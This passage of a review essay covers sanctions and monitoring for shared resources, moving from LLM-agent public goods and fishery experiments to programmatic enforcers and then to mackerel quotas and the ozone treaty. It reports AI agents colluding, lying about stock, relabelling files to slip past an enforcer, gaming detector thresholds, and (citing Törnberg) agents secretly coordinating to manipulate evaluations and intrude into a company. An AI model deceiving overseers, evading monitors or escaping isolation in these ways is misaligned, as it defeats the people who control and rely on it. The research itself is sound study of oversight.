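The shared rule apparently helped most, although its effect depended on the model. With voting but no imitation, GPT-4o's villages lasted 16.7 rounds, while the two other models' villages averaged 32.3. Villages with fines but no agreed rule collapsed early. Similarly, people in laboratory experiments gained little from penalties until they could talk about them.

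However, no language-model villages were run without fines, so it is unclear from these runs whether fines helped. In the published settings, imposing a fine also costs nothing. If the language-model runs used the same setting, villagers had no reason to leave the punishing to others, so second-order free-riding did not arise.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of restraint, because a run ended as soon as one villager starved. Some villages with altruistic members failed because they fished too little. When the lake's fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1's villages often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30. One DeepSeek-R1 village began with a rule that everyone should fish at full effort. By round 10 the rule had dropped to 60 percent effort, and by round 50 it called for penalties for anyone outside a narrow range.

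### Choosing to live with sanctions

In an earlier experiment, people who could choose between a community with sanctions and one without mostly ended up in the one with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven agents, all using the same model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Punishing and rewarding others cost the same as in the experiment with people.

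The last five models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning community | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
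| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse, and GPT-4o's agents never punished. Some agents may have avoided punishing others to prevent retaliation. Among the models that cooperated increasingly over time, about 31 percent of the written reasons for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, even though the agents' labels changed every round, which made it hard to retaliate in later rounds.

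Rewards don't reduce the group's total, since they only move tokens from one member to another. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens, the one spent and 3 taken from the target. This loss probably explains why Llama's groups earned slightly less per round than GPT-4o's (46.8 tokens versus 48.1), even though they contributed 5 tokens more.

The high contributions do not show that sanctions worked. Llama's agents still contributed 18.8 tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment so that it took only 1 token from the target, and 18.5 when they tripled the price of punishing. The agents seem to have contributed by default, and a group that relies mostly on rewards has little to use against a member that does not. Human communities that could only reward did poorly for that reason.

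The finding that reasoning models free-ride more is also tentative. The runs took place between January and March 2025, and two of the five reasoning setups had only one run. In the later energy experiment, more reasoning made Gemini's agents more restrained and left the others about the same. The effect seems to depend on the model and the problem.

### Penalties that lowered contributions

A better test is to run the same game with and without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The study used the rules of the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, in which each player receives 20 tokens a round.

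| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

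Punishment slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every size. Among the people Teo compares them with, it raised contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. However, without punishment, those people had nearly stopped contributing by the last round, while the agents were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens, so there was much less room for punishment to raise the agents' contributions.

Three of the six models mostly punished the members who contributed most, as players in Athens and Muscat often did. Revenge does not explain the models' behavior, since being punished in one round had almost no bearing on whether an agent punished in the next. Two of the three models already targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

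The results are sensitive to wording. Teo tried four names for the same penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution was 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points", a bigger difference than the penalty itself had made. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens when the penalty was called a "fee", slightly more than it had without any penalty. The software that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the data show.

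These results give reason to doubt that adding a punishment option will make agents cooperate. They are weaker evidence that punishment does harm, because the drops are small and changing a label can reverse one of them.

### Rules written by agents and by a search

Agents might use penalties better if a rule told them when to punish. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of writing such rules for groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents. Some groups started with no rules and voted on amendments every ten rounds. Others had to follow rules from an automated search that had written and tested many versions beforehand. A third set never had rules.

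The groups played a resource-gathering game on a grid, a trading game, and a public goods game in which a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In all three, an overseer removed the worst-performing agent every ten rounds.

In 30 sets of deliberations, no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another. In 29 of them, the agents adopted penalties for someone else to impose, such as a 5 percent deduction for contributing too little. Nothing in the simulation carried out those deductions, so the rules depended on agents choosing to obey them.

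For the public goods game, the search produced three rules: players must contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, and announce every round that they will contribute fully. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combined earnings and survival and had a practical maximum of about 0.6. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups without rules scored 0.34.

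The agents probably never used the punishment rule. The scoring's measure of conflict, which the appendix defines as the share of tokens spent on punishment, was zero in all 120 runs of the public goods game. The main text defines conflict as free-riding within teams, but that is hard to reconcile with a zero in groups that earned so little. More likely, agents with the search's rules contributed everything because the rules told them to, and agents without rules tolerated free-riders. The researchers did not test the order to contribute without the threat of punishment, so it is unknown how much the threat added.

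Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups are reluctant to write sanctions against their own members, but there are simpler explanations. Only ten of the 30 deliberations concerned the public goods game, the only game with an action designed for punishment. The published instructions for deliberation did not mention that action, though the instructions for the search listed it and its price. Punishing was also risky because the overseer in that game removed whoever had the least wealth.

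When the researchers changed the game so that every token in the pot lost value, agents with rules from the search kept contributing everything and scored lowest, at 0.48. Groups without rules scored 0.51, and groups that could amend their rules scored 0.54. A fixed catch limit could fail in the same way if the fish stock changed and nobody could revise the limit.

### How much the simulations can show

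The experiments with penalties used older models than the experiments without them.

| Study | Models | Could agents punish? | Runs or groups per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, o3-mini | Yes | 5, or 1 for two setups |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and four smaller models | Yes | 10 |
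| Teo | Six sizes of Qwen 2.5 | Yes | 24 groups |
| Niranjani and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Yes, in the public goods game | 10 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Grok-4.3 | No | 10 |
| Willis and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | No | 100 simulated populations |
| Huynh and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.20 | No | 10 |

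All the models that could punish others in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones are mostly small, inexpensive versions, and none of the studies includes the strongest models in use in late 2026. Those models plan much better, which could help them protect a shared resource or exploit agents that restrain themselves.

Five or ten runs per condition are enough to detect only large differences. The jump in overuse in the energy experiment is large enough, since every run just past the threshold had more overuse than every run at the threshold. Many of the differences between models of similar quality are too small to detect with so few runs.

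A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat what it learned about it in training. Teo found signs of this in the 32-billion model, which contributed 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as textbooks on repeated games would suggest. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model almost always contributed as usual, although no one could punish it afterwards. Teo concludes that it recalls a response for a type of game and does not work out the best move in its current position. This isn't true of all models, since GPT-4o's kings in Borah's game waited until the last round and then took nearly everything.

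Researchers have tried to make it less useful for agents to recall what they know about these games. Gupta and colleagues didn't tell agents how actions turned into payoffs, so the agents had to learn this by fishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story about a community project. They ran this version only once. Llama's agents behaved as before, while free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent of o1-mini's decisions. Huynh and colleagues removed the game's name and loaded words such as "disaster" from the prompt, and most agents still contributed about an equal share.

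Most of these groups also consisted of copies of one model, which tend to behave alike. Agents from different companies, working for different owners, may find it harder to agree on what counts as overuse.

None of the experiments with penalties included a dominant user. Every agent could take or contribute as much as the others, and a fine hurt any one of them as much as any other. Borah's kings had far more power than their neighbours but faced no penalties. It is still unknown whether several weaker language-model agents would act together against one that can empty the pool, given that many won't give up a single token to punish an equal.

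## Monitors and penalties built into groups of AI agents

Many AI agents won't give up earnings to punish one another, but the designers of a shared system can have a program do it. The program reads a public record of what each agent did, checks whether any agent broke a published rule, and applies a fixed penalty. It has no earnings to protect, so second-order free-riding does not arise. It resembles a guard that a group pays for in advance, except that each extra check by the program adds almost no expense.

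Agents that work for different owners may need this kind of outside enforcement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of API credits for an online service. The agents can exhaust the pool even if each pursues its own task sensibly. Where several organisations share a resource, agents that limit their use quickly lose out to agents that don't.

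### A market with enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built such an enforcer and tested it on firms that collude. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training each model to behave well may not be enough when models act in groups, so designers should also shape the agents' incentives and accountability.

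In the test, two firms run by language models make the same two products. Each round, they choose how much of each to make, and prices fall as total output rises. If each firm concentrates on a different product, both can charge more. They can drift into this arrangement without exchanging messages.

The enforcer works as follows:

1. Before the first round, it publishes a file of rules called the manifest. The file lists the standings a firm can have (mainly active, warned, fined and suspended), the permitted moves between them, and the penalties. One rule requires firms to choose their quantities independently, or else move from active to warned.
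2. A program called the Oracle examines output and market shares. It looks for firms that change output in step, firms whose output stays unusually similar, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. If a figure crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case. No language model takes part in this judgement.
3. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalty if the manifest permits it at that point. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds.
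4. The Controller also lifts penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of better conduct earn a credit that can lower a fine by one level. Firms get no such relief while the market is too concentrated, which with two firms means that one makes more than about 77 percent of a product.
5. Every case and penalty goes into a log that the programs can add to but not rewrite. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules applied.

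Each round, both firms receive a notice of their own standing, their rival's standing, and what they must do to recover.

The penalties are meant to meet the same deterrence condition as in the pool of 120, except that the extra profit from colluding replaces the gain from overuse.

### What enforcement added to a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did 90 runs under each of three conditions: the firms had no rules, a written ban on collusion in their instructions, or the enforced rules. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against one another.

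| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written ban barely helped, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93).

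The firms often broke the rules even after seeing them. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no penalties. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid about $3,000 in fines by round 25 and had not yet had a clean round.

Severe collusion fell sharply, but the enforced condition added both penalties and regular personal feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the fines contributed. The researchers also measured collusion with the same kinds of figures that the Oracle monitored, and firms received notices telling them to diversify. Firms could therefore have learned to satisfy the detector while keeping prices high in some other way. Profits fell by 16 percent, but fines account for part of that.

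A written rule can work much better than this one did. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave an agent a confidential file and a choice between a specialist in its own organisation and one outside it. The rule forbade sending the file outside without permission. Agents broke it in 46 of 384 runs when they had not seen it, in 27 when they had a brief version, and in none when they had a detailed one.

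The detailed version ruled out excuses, such as relabelling the file, and told the agent what to do instead. The agent also gave up little by complying, since asking for permission and then using the outside specialist earned 9 points, compared with 10 for breaking the rule. The ban on collusion offered firms no substitute for the profit from dividing the market. Clear instructions may therefore be enough when an agent loses little by showing restraint, but a dominant user with much to gain is harder to restrain.

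### From collusion to overuse

*Institutional AI* tested escalating penalties against market collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the same penalties to work for a shared resource if designers replace the detectors, but they have not tested this.

Overuse could be easier to detect than collusion when use is metered, because each user's excess is a single number, whereas the Oracle had to infer coordination from patterns of output. Users of a shared resource also have more reason than colluding firms to support the enforcer. Most users lose when one of them takes too much, while colluding firms gain at their customers' expense and would be better off without enforcement.

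Fines set as a share of the proceeds have an advantage against large users because they grow with the amount taken. In the pool of 120, a 35 percent fine would be 10.5 units for a user who took 30 and 15.75 for one who took 45. If the enforcer caught every breach, these fines would exceed the users' net gains of 7.5 and 15. If the users also refused to share in the repair, their gains would rise to 15 and 30, and the enforcer would need the 75 percent fine.

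The Controller's slowness is a more serious difficulty. When it acted at all, its first measure took effect in about the fifth round. In Borah's experiment, pools with a king lasted 3.8 rounds on average with GPT-5, 2 with Llama-3.3-70B, and about one with GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so a warning in round five would have come too late. An enforcer for a living resource would need to act on the first large breach, or physically limit what anyone can take. The market test also had no dominant user, because its two firms had equal capacity.

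In a closer test, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents manage a simulated fishery. They propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. Rules that pass take effect automatically and can penalise excessive catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. In some versions, the lake could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted them down. Removing a member is harsher than fining an overuser, but the result shows that a group won't necessarily use an enforcer it has available.

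Publishing a limit can slightly increase the number of requests for exactly that amount. Abdullah X had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, with a cap of 30 each. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the cap's value was hidden, compared with 7 when it was visible. Among agents told to maximise everyone's total benefit, the count rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both counts to zero.

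### Voluntary sanctions against top-down enforcement

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared enforcement by peers with enforcement by a program in one setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds without outside interference, Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat in three batches, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

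Each condition added one arrangement to a market in which agents could already talk. The table gives the earnings of an average honest agent.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no cheats added | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program completes the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and replace partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Top-down governance: a program warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
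| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions: pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The governing program followed the design of *Institutional AI*. It acted, for example, when an agent cheated in more than 40 percent of its trades over five rounds, or cheated the same partner three times. Its fines were 2, 4 and 6 units, followed by a three-round suspension. Honest agents earned almost twice as much under this program as with voluntary sanctions, and their earnings stayed high as cheats joined the group. Earnings were also most equal under this program, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 compared with 0.22 under mediation.

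Ng and Shen's explanation for the poor result of voluntary sanctions, second-order free-riding, can't be complete. If nobody had punished anyone, agents should have earned about as much as they did with talk alone, yet they earned 41 percent less even before the first programmed cheat arrived. The sanctions may have lowered earnings directly, since each unit spent on them destroyed four, or the fear of them may have discouraged trade.

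Each condition had only one run, so the 7 percent advantage of governance over talk alone could be chance. In a later run with mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, and honest agents earned 14 percent *more*. The much larger gap between governance and voluntary sanctions is less likely to be chance.

### Mediators and contracts

Mediation came first in that market because it prevented cheating instead of punishing it. When both partners handed a trade to the mediator, neither could keep the other's goods.

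*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile in four short games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Six models played, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and every combination played three times. Under repetition, the same players met again with 80 percent probability after each round. Under reputation, players met new partners and saw those partners' records. A mediator chose for any player that delegated to it, following a plan the players had seen. A contract set payments between players based on what each one did.

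A contract in the prisoner's dilemma shows why these payments work. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment acts as a fine, but it goes to the victim, so it doesn't reduce the players' combined earnings.

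In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
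| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation among self-interested players, so the gaps between their results reflect how well the models used them. Contracts beat mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. This difference disappeared once users had abandoned the weaker models.

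Contracts did worse than talk alone in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to negotiate a new contract for every trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without them, and they broke more than a fifth of the contracts that came due. Agents might need to sign a quota for a shared resource only once a season, which makes it more like the contracts in *CoopEval*.

Neither study included a resource that could run out. Mediators and contracts also depend on consent, and a dominant user has the least reason to agree. If three users of the pool let a mediator limit their harvest and the fourth refuses, the fourth can take what they leave. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use the same tools to collude against outsiders.

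### Legitimacy, proportion and repair

An enforcer can reduce overuse and still treat agents, and the people they work for, badly. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make sanctions central because sanctions give rules consequences, but they do not call for more punishment. Their abstract separates the sanction itself from what makes it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and lists punishment cascades and failures of repair among the dangers.

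The market enforcer met some of these demands. It told penalised firms what to change, started with a warning that carried no fine, and let firms earn their way back to good standing. It was weaker on legitimacy because the researchers wrote the rules and chose the fines. In the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied, most users could usually help change the rules. For AI agents, the consent of the people who own them or depend on the resource may matter more than the agents' own. The position paper argues that humans should have a say in the values built into such institutions for as long as they bear the consequences.

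Some evidence suggests that repair is practical. In Abdullah X's experiment, one version of the enforcer blocked forbidden actions but let the agent try something else. It blocked actions in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task within the rules. If a block had ended the run, all 51 tasks would have failed.

The position paper proposes tests that vary the resource, the mix of agents, the type of enforcement and how agents regain good standing. It reports no results, so its claim that these features matter for AI agents rests mostly on human experience.

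### Who controls the enforcer, and what it can't see

A program with fixed rules can't be bribed, but someone could bribe whoever edits them. The manifest's fingerprint would reveal a change to the rules, but not whether the original rules were fair.

The risk is greater if the enforcer is a language model with discretion. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had models play public bodies, such as a treasury and a parliament, under three invented systems of government. Another model judged the transcripts for abuses of power. With GPT-5 mini, severe abuse appeared in 10 percent of runs where authority was spread out and overseen collectively, and in 50 percent under one of the other systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate ranged from zero to 40 percent across the three systems. Qwen3.5-4B committed severe abuse in every run. Light safeguards did not reliably prevent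 the worst cases. Judging by the percentages, most conditions probably had only about ten runs, but the rates are high enough to be a reason against giving a model unchecked power to fine others.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends recording an enforcer's decisions and the reasons for them, tying its authority to its performance, and allowing independent appeals. But rewarding past performance can entrench those already in charge, and an appeal to a similar model may repeat the original bias.

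An enforcer also needs data that agents can't manipulate. Abdullah X tested an enforcer that trusted a file's current label, which agents could change. In the 96 runs designed to expose this weakness, agents got 22 forbidden transfers past it. A second enforcer checked the file's original permission instead and let none through. The equivalent for a shared resource is a meter that the user can't adjust. Borah's kings almost always lied about the stock when they could, so an enforcer that relied on a king's figures would set the wrong limits.

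Users can empty a pool even if they all obey the limits, when those limits are based on false data. If the pool of 120 units has fallen to 90 but the enforcer still believes it is full and allows each of the four users 15 units per round, they will empty it within two rounds.

Dominant agents can also evade monitoring and sanctions by using several identities or changing them. Törnberg points out that operators can copy or replace agents, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. A user with two accounts could take 15 units through each, and both accounts would appear to follow the rule. An agent facing suspension could return under a new name, with a clean record and another free warning. Törnberg proposes holding the human or organisation behind the agents responsible.

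Agents may attack the monitoring itself. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate in July 2026, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face to learn about the evaluation system.

Users may be able to leave an enforcer that abuses its power. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), 30 GPT-6 Luna agents can found, join and leave centres of authority. Each agent sees its own outcomes but not how a centre exploits others, so a centre could cheat members one at a time without anyone noticing a pattern. Leaving is also a weak remedy in a commons, because those who leave may keep using the resource.

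### Peers or a program

With reliable meters in place, monitoring by a program is usually cheaper than monitoring by peers. The program can check every user every round, and because it catches nearly every violation, fines can be much smaller. Peers have an advantage where there are no meters but neighbours can see one another's work, as on a canal.

Peers and programs also make different mistakes. Peers may punish out of spite or believe false rumours. The most damaging saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market cited real trades but added claims about motives that nobody could check. Gossip doesn't affect a program, but one with a badly chosen threshold misjudges every user in the same way every round. Users can also learn the threshold. In that market, an agent that cheated in two of every five trades, and spread its cheating among partners, would have stayed just within the 40 percent limit.

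Whether peers are harder to capture than a single central enforcer depends on how many of them are needed to deter a dominant user. If any one of three neighbours can do it, the user must win over or frighten all three, but if deterrence needs all three, as it did when the dominant user took 45 units, winning over one is enough. A program that can impose the whole penalty by itself removes that weakness, provided the dominant user can't change the program's rules or data.

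In these experiments, the enforcer could deduct a fine or block an action, and the agents could not refuse. A real enforcer has that power only if it controls something the dominant agent needs, such as computing capacity or access to the resource.

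## Monitoring and penalties between states and between firms

No enforcer stands above sovereign states, so each has to rely on what it can do to the others. James Madison addressed a similar problem within a single government in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788). He argued that written limits on each branch would not hold alone, and that the people who run a branch also need "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. For example, a president can veto a bill, and will want to if it weakens the presidency.

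Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so his remedy was to split it into two houses. Countries can rarely split a strong neighbour, and a government can leave a treaty it dislikes, whereas Madison's branches were all bound by one constitution. A country still needs both means and motive to restrain an overuser. It must have something the overuser wants and a reason to withhold it even at a loss.

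### Mackerel without agreed shares

Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic swim through the waters of several countries and the international waters between them. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises how much fishers can safely catch. The coastal states (Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, the UK and the EU) have usually adopted that figure as the total catch limit. Each then sets its own quota, and so does Russia, which fishes mainly in international waters.

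In 2024, ICES told the coastal states that their combined quotas had exceeded its advised catch every year since 2010, as Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring* reports. In 2021, for example, ICES advised a catch of at most 852,000 tonnes, but the quotas came to about 1.2 million and boats caught nearly 1.1 million.

This comes from a dispute over shares rather than from poor monitoring, since governments announce their quotas and count most of the landings. Mackerel spread north-west from about 2007, and Iceland, which had caught almost none, was soon catching more than 100,000 tonnes a year. Iceland and the Faroes wanted shares that matched the fish now in their waters, while countries with older fisheries pointed to their past catches. It is as if the four users of the pool of 120 agreed to take 60 in total and then claimed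 20 each, which adds up to 80.

The UK, Norway and the Faroes agreed on mackerel shares in 2024, and Iceland joined them in an arrangement for 2026, but the EU stayed outside both. Talks that included the EU ended without progress in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

Buyers have imposed one penalty. All the mackerel, herring and blue whiting fisheries in the region have lost their certificates from the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), whose label identifies sustainable fisheries for shoppers. The MSC estimates that over a decade boats caught about 7.5 million tonnes more from the three stocks than scientists advised, according to *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* in the Russian trade paper Fishnews. A fleet loses the label even if its own government asked for a modest share,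 so the penalty gives individual governments little reason to ask for less.

Governments can target penalties more precisely. In August 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel from the Faroes, which had more than tripled their share of the herring catch, and closed its ports to boats carrying the fish. It lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroes had cut their herring quota from about 105,000 tonnes to 40,000. The Faroes are a small country that depends on fish exports, so they had a lot to lose.

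Russia is harder to restrain. It set its 2026 mackerel quota at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 percent of the total, almost five times the share it held in 2004. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, voted to cap Russia's catch there at 1,495 tonnes. According to a European Commission statement published by Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or transfer fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland also bar such boats from their ports. Russia objected, and NEAFC's rules do not bind a member that objects to a measure, but the other members don't need Russia's consent to refuse services to its boats.

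The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the EU had turned away vessels carrying Russian mackerel before the cap took effect on 28 August. A country that has already cut most of its trade with Russia loses little by refusing a port call, but one that still depends on that trade loses more. The Commission does not list Norway or the Faroes among those closing their ports. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the Faroese government has decided to go ahead with its yearly fisheries talks with Russia. A dominant user can weaken a coalition by offering one of its members something, as in the example where three neighbours had to act together.

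The punishers' own record weakens their case. Russia's 22.5 percent implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes for 2026, while ICES had advised about 175,000. The total was about 125,000 tonnes above that advice, an excess nearly twice Russia's quota. The cap for Russia is half a percent of the total, roughly a tenth of its 2004 share, so a Russian official could fairly call it a punishment presented as a quota.

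In November 2026 NEAFC members adopted the 2027 catch limit that ICES scientists had advised, 352,938 tonnes, and again gave Russia half a percent of it, with sanctions if it takes more. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*, whose information comes from Russia's fisheries institute. Following the advice was easier this time because ICES had just doubled the advised catch. The sanctions can have contributed little to that increase, since they had been in force for only weeks when the new advice came out, and there is no evidence yet on whether Russian boats are catching less.

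### The ozone treaty and its trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects a different kind of commons, the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Any country's emissions thin the layer for everybody. The treaty set deadlines for countries to reduce and then end their production and use of CFCs.

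The drafters of the Montreal Protocol worried that factories would move to countries that refused to sign. Members therefore agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to ban imports from them of products, such as refrigerators, that contained the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership.

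A small calculation shows how the trade restrictions work. Suppose eleven countries each earn 1 unit from trading the affected goods with each of the other ten, and giving up CFCs leaves a country 4 units worse off. Members trade these goods only with members. If five of the other ten have joined, a country has five trading partners whether it joins or not, so joining leaves it 4 units worse off. If eight have joined, joining gives it eight partners instead of two, so it gains 6 units from trade and loses 4 from giving up CFCs. If seven have joined, the gain and the loss are equal.

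The members also lose trade by refusing to deal with outsiders, but this loss shrinks as membership grows and disappears when everyone has joined. By contrast, peer punishers usually have to keep bearing losses as long as anyone is tempted to cheat. The risk is at the start, when there are few members and countries lose little by staying out. To reduce this risk, the treaty did not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

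Money also helped. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. Because nearly every country faced the trade ban and many poorer ones also got help, it is hard to tell how much the ban and the money each contributed. The temptation to stay out was also modest, because chemical companies were finding substitutes and rich countries expected to gain from fewer skin cancers even if they acted alone.

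In 1995 Russia, a powerful member of the Montreal Protocol, announced that it could not stop producing CFCs by the treaty's 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its CFC exports, asked for better data and made aid conditional on progress. Russia might well have resisted a fine, but it wanted the money. Foreign donors then paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000, about five years late.

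Every country in the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and members have ended about 99 percent of their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2022, their scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and earlier elsewhere.

### Tracing a banned gas

Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting gases to the Montreal Protocol's secretariat, so the reports won't reveal a violation if a government lies or doesn't know what its factories are doing. Measurements of the air provide an independent check. Reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006, so its concentration should have fallen at a steady or rising rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen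 by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

The measurement suggested a breach but did not show who was responsible. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11 legally, so the researchers first checked whether demolition could explain the rise, and found that unlikely. Differences between the hemispheres suggested a source in the north, probably in eastern Asia.

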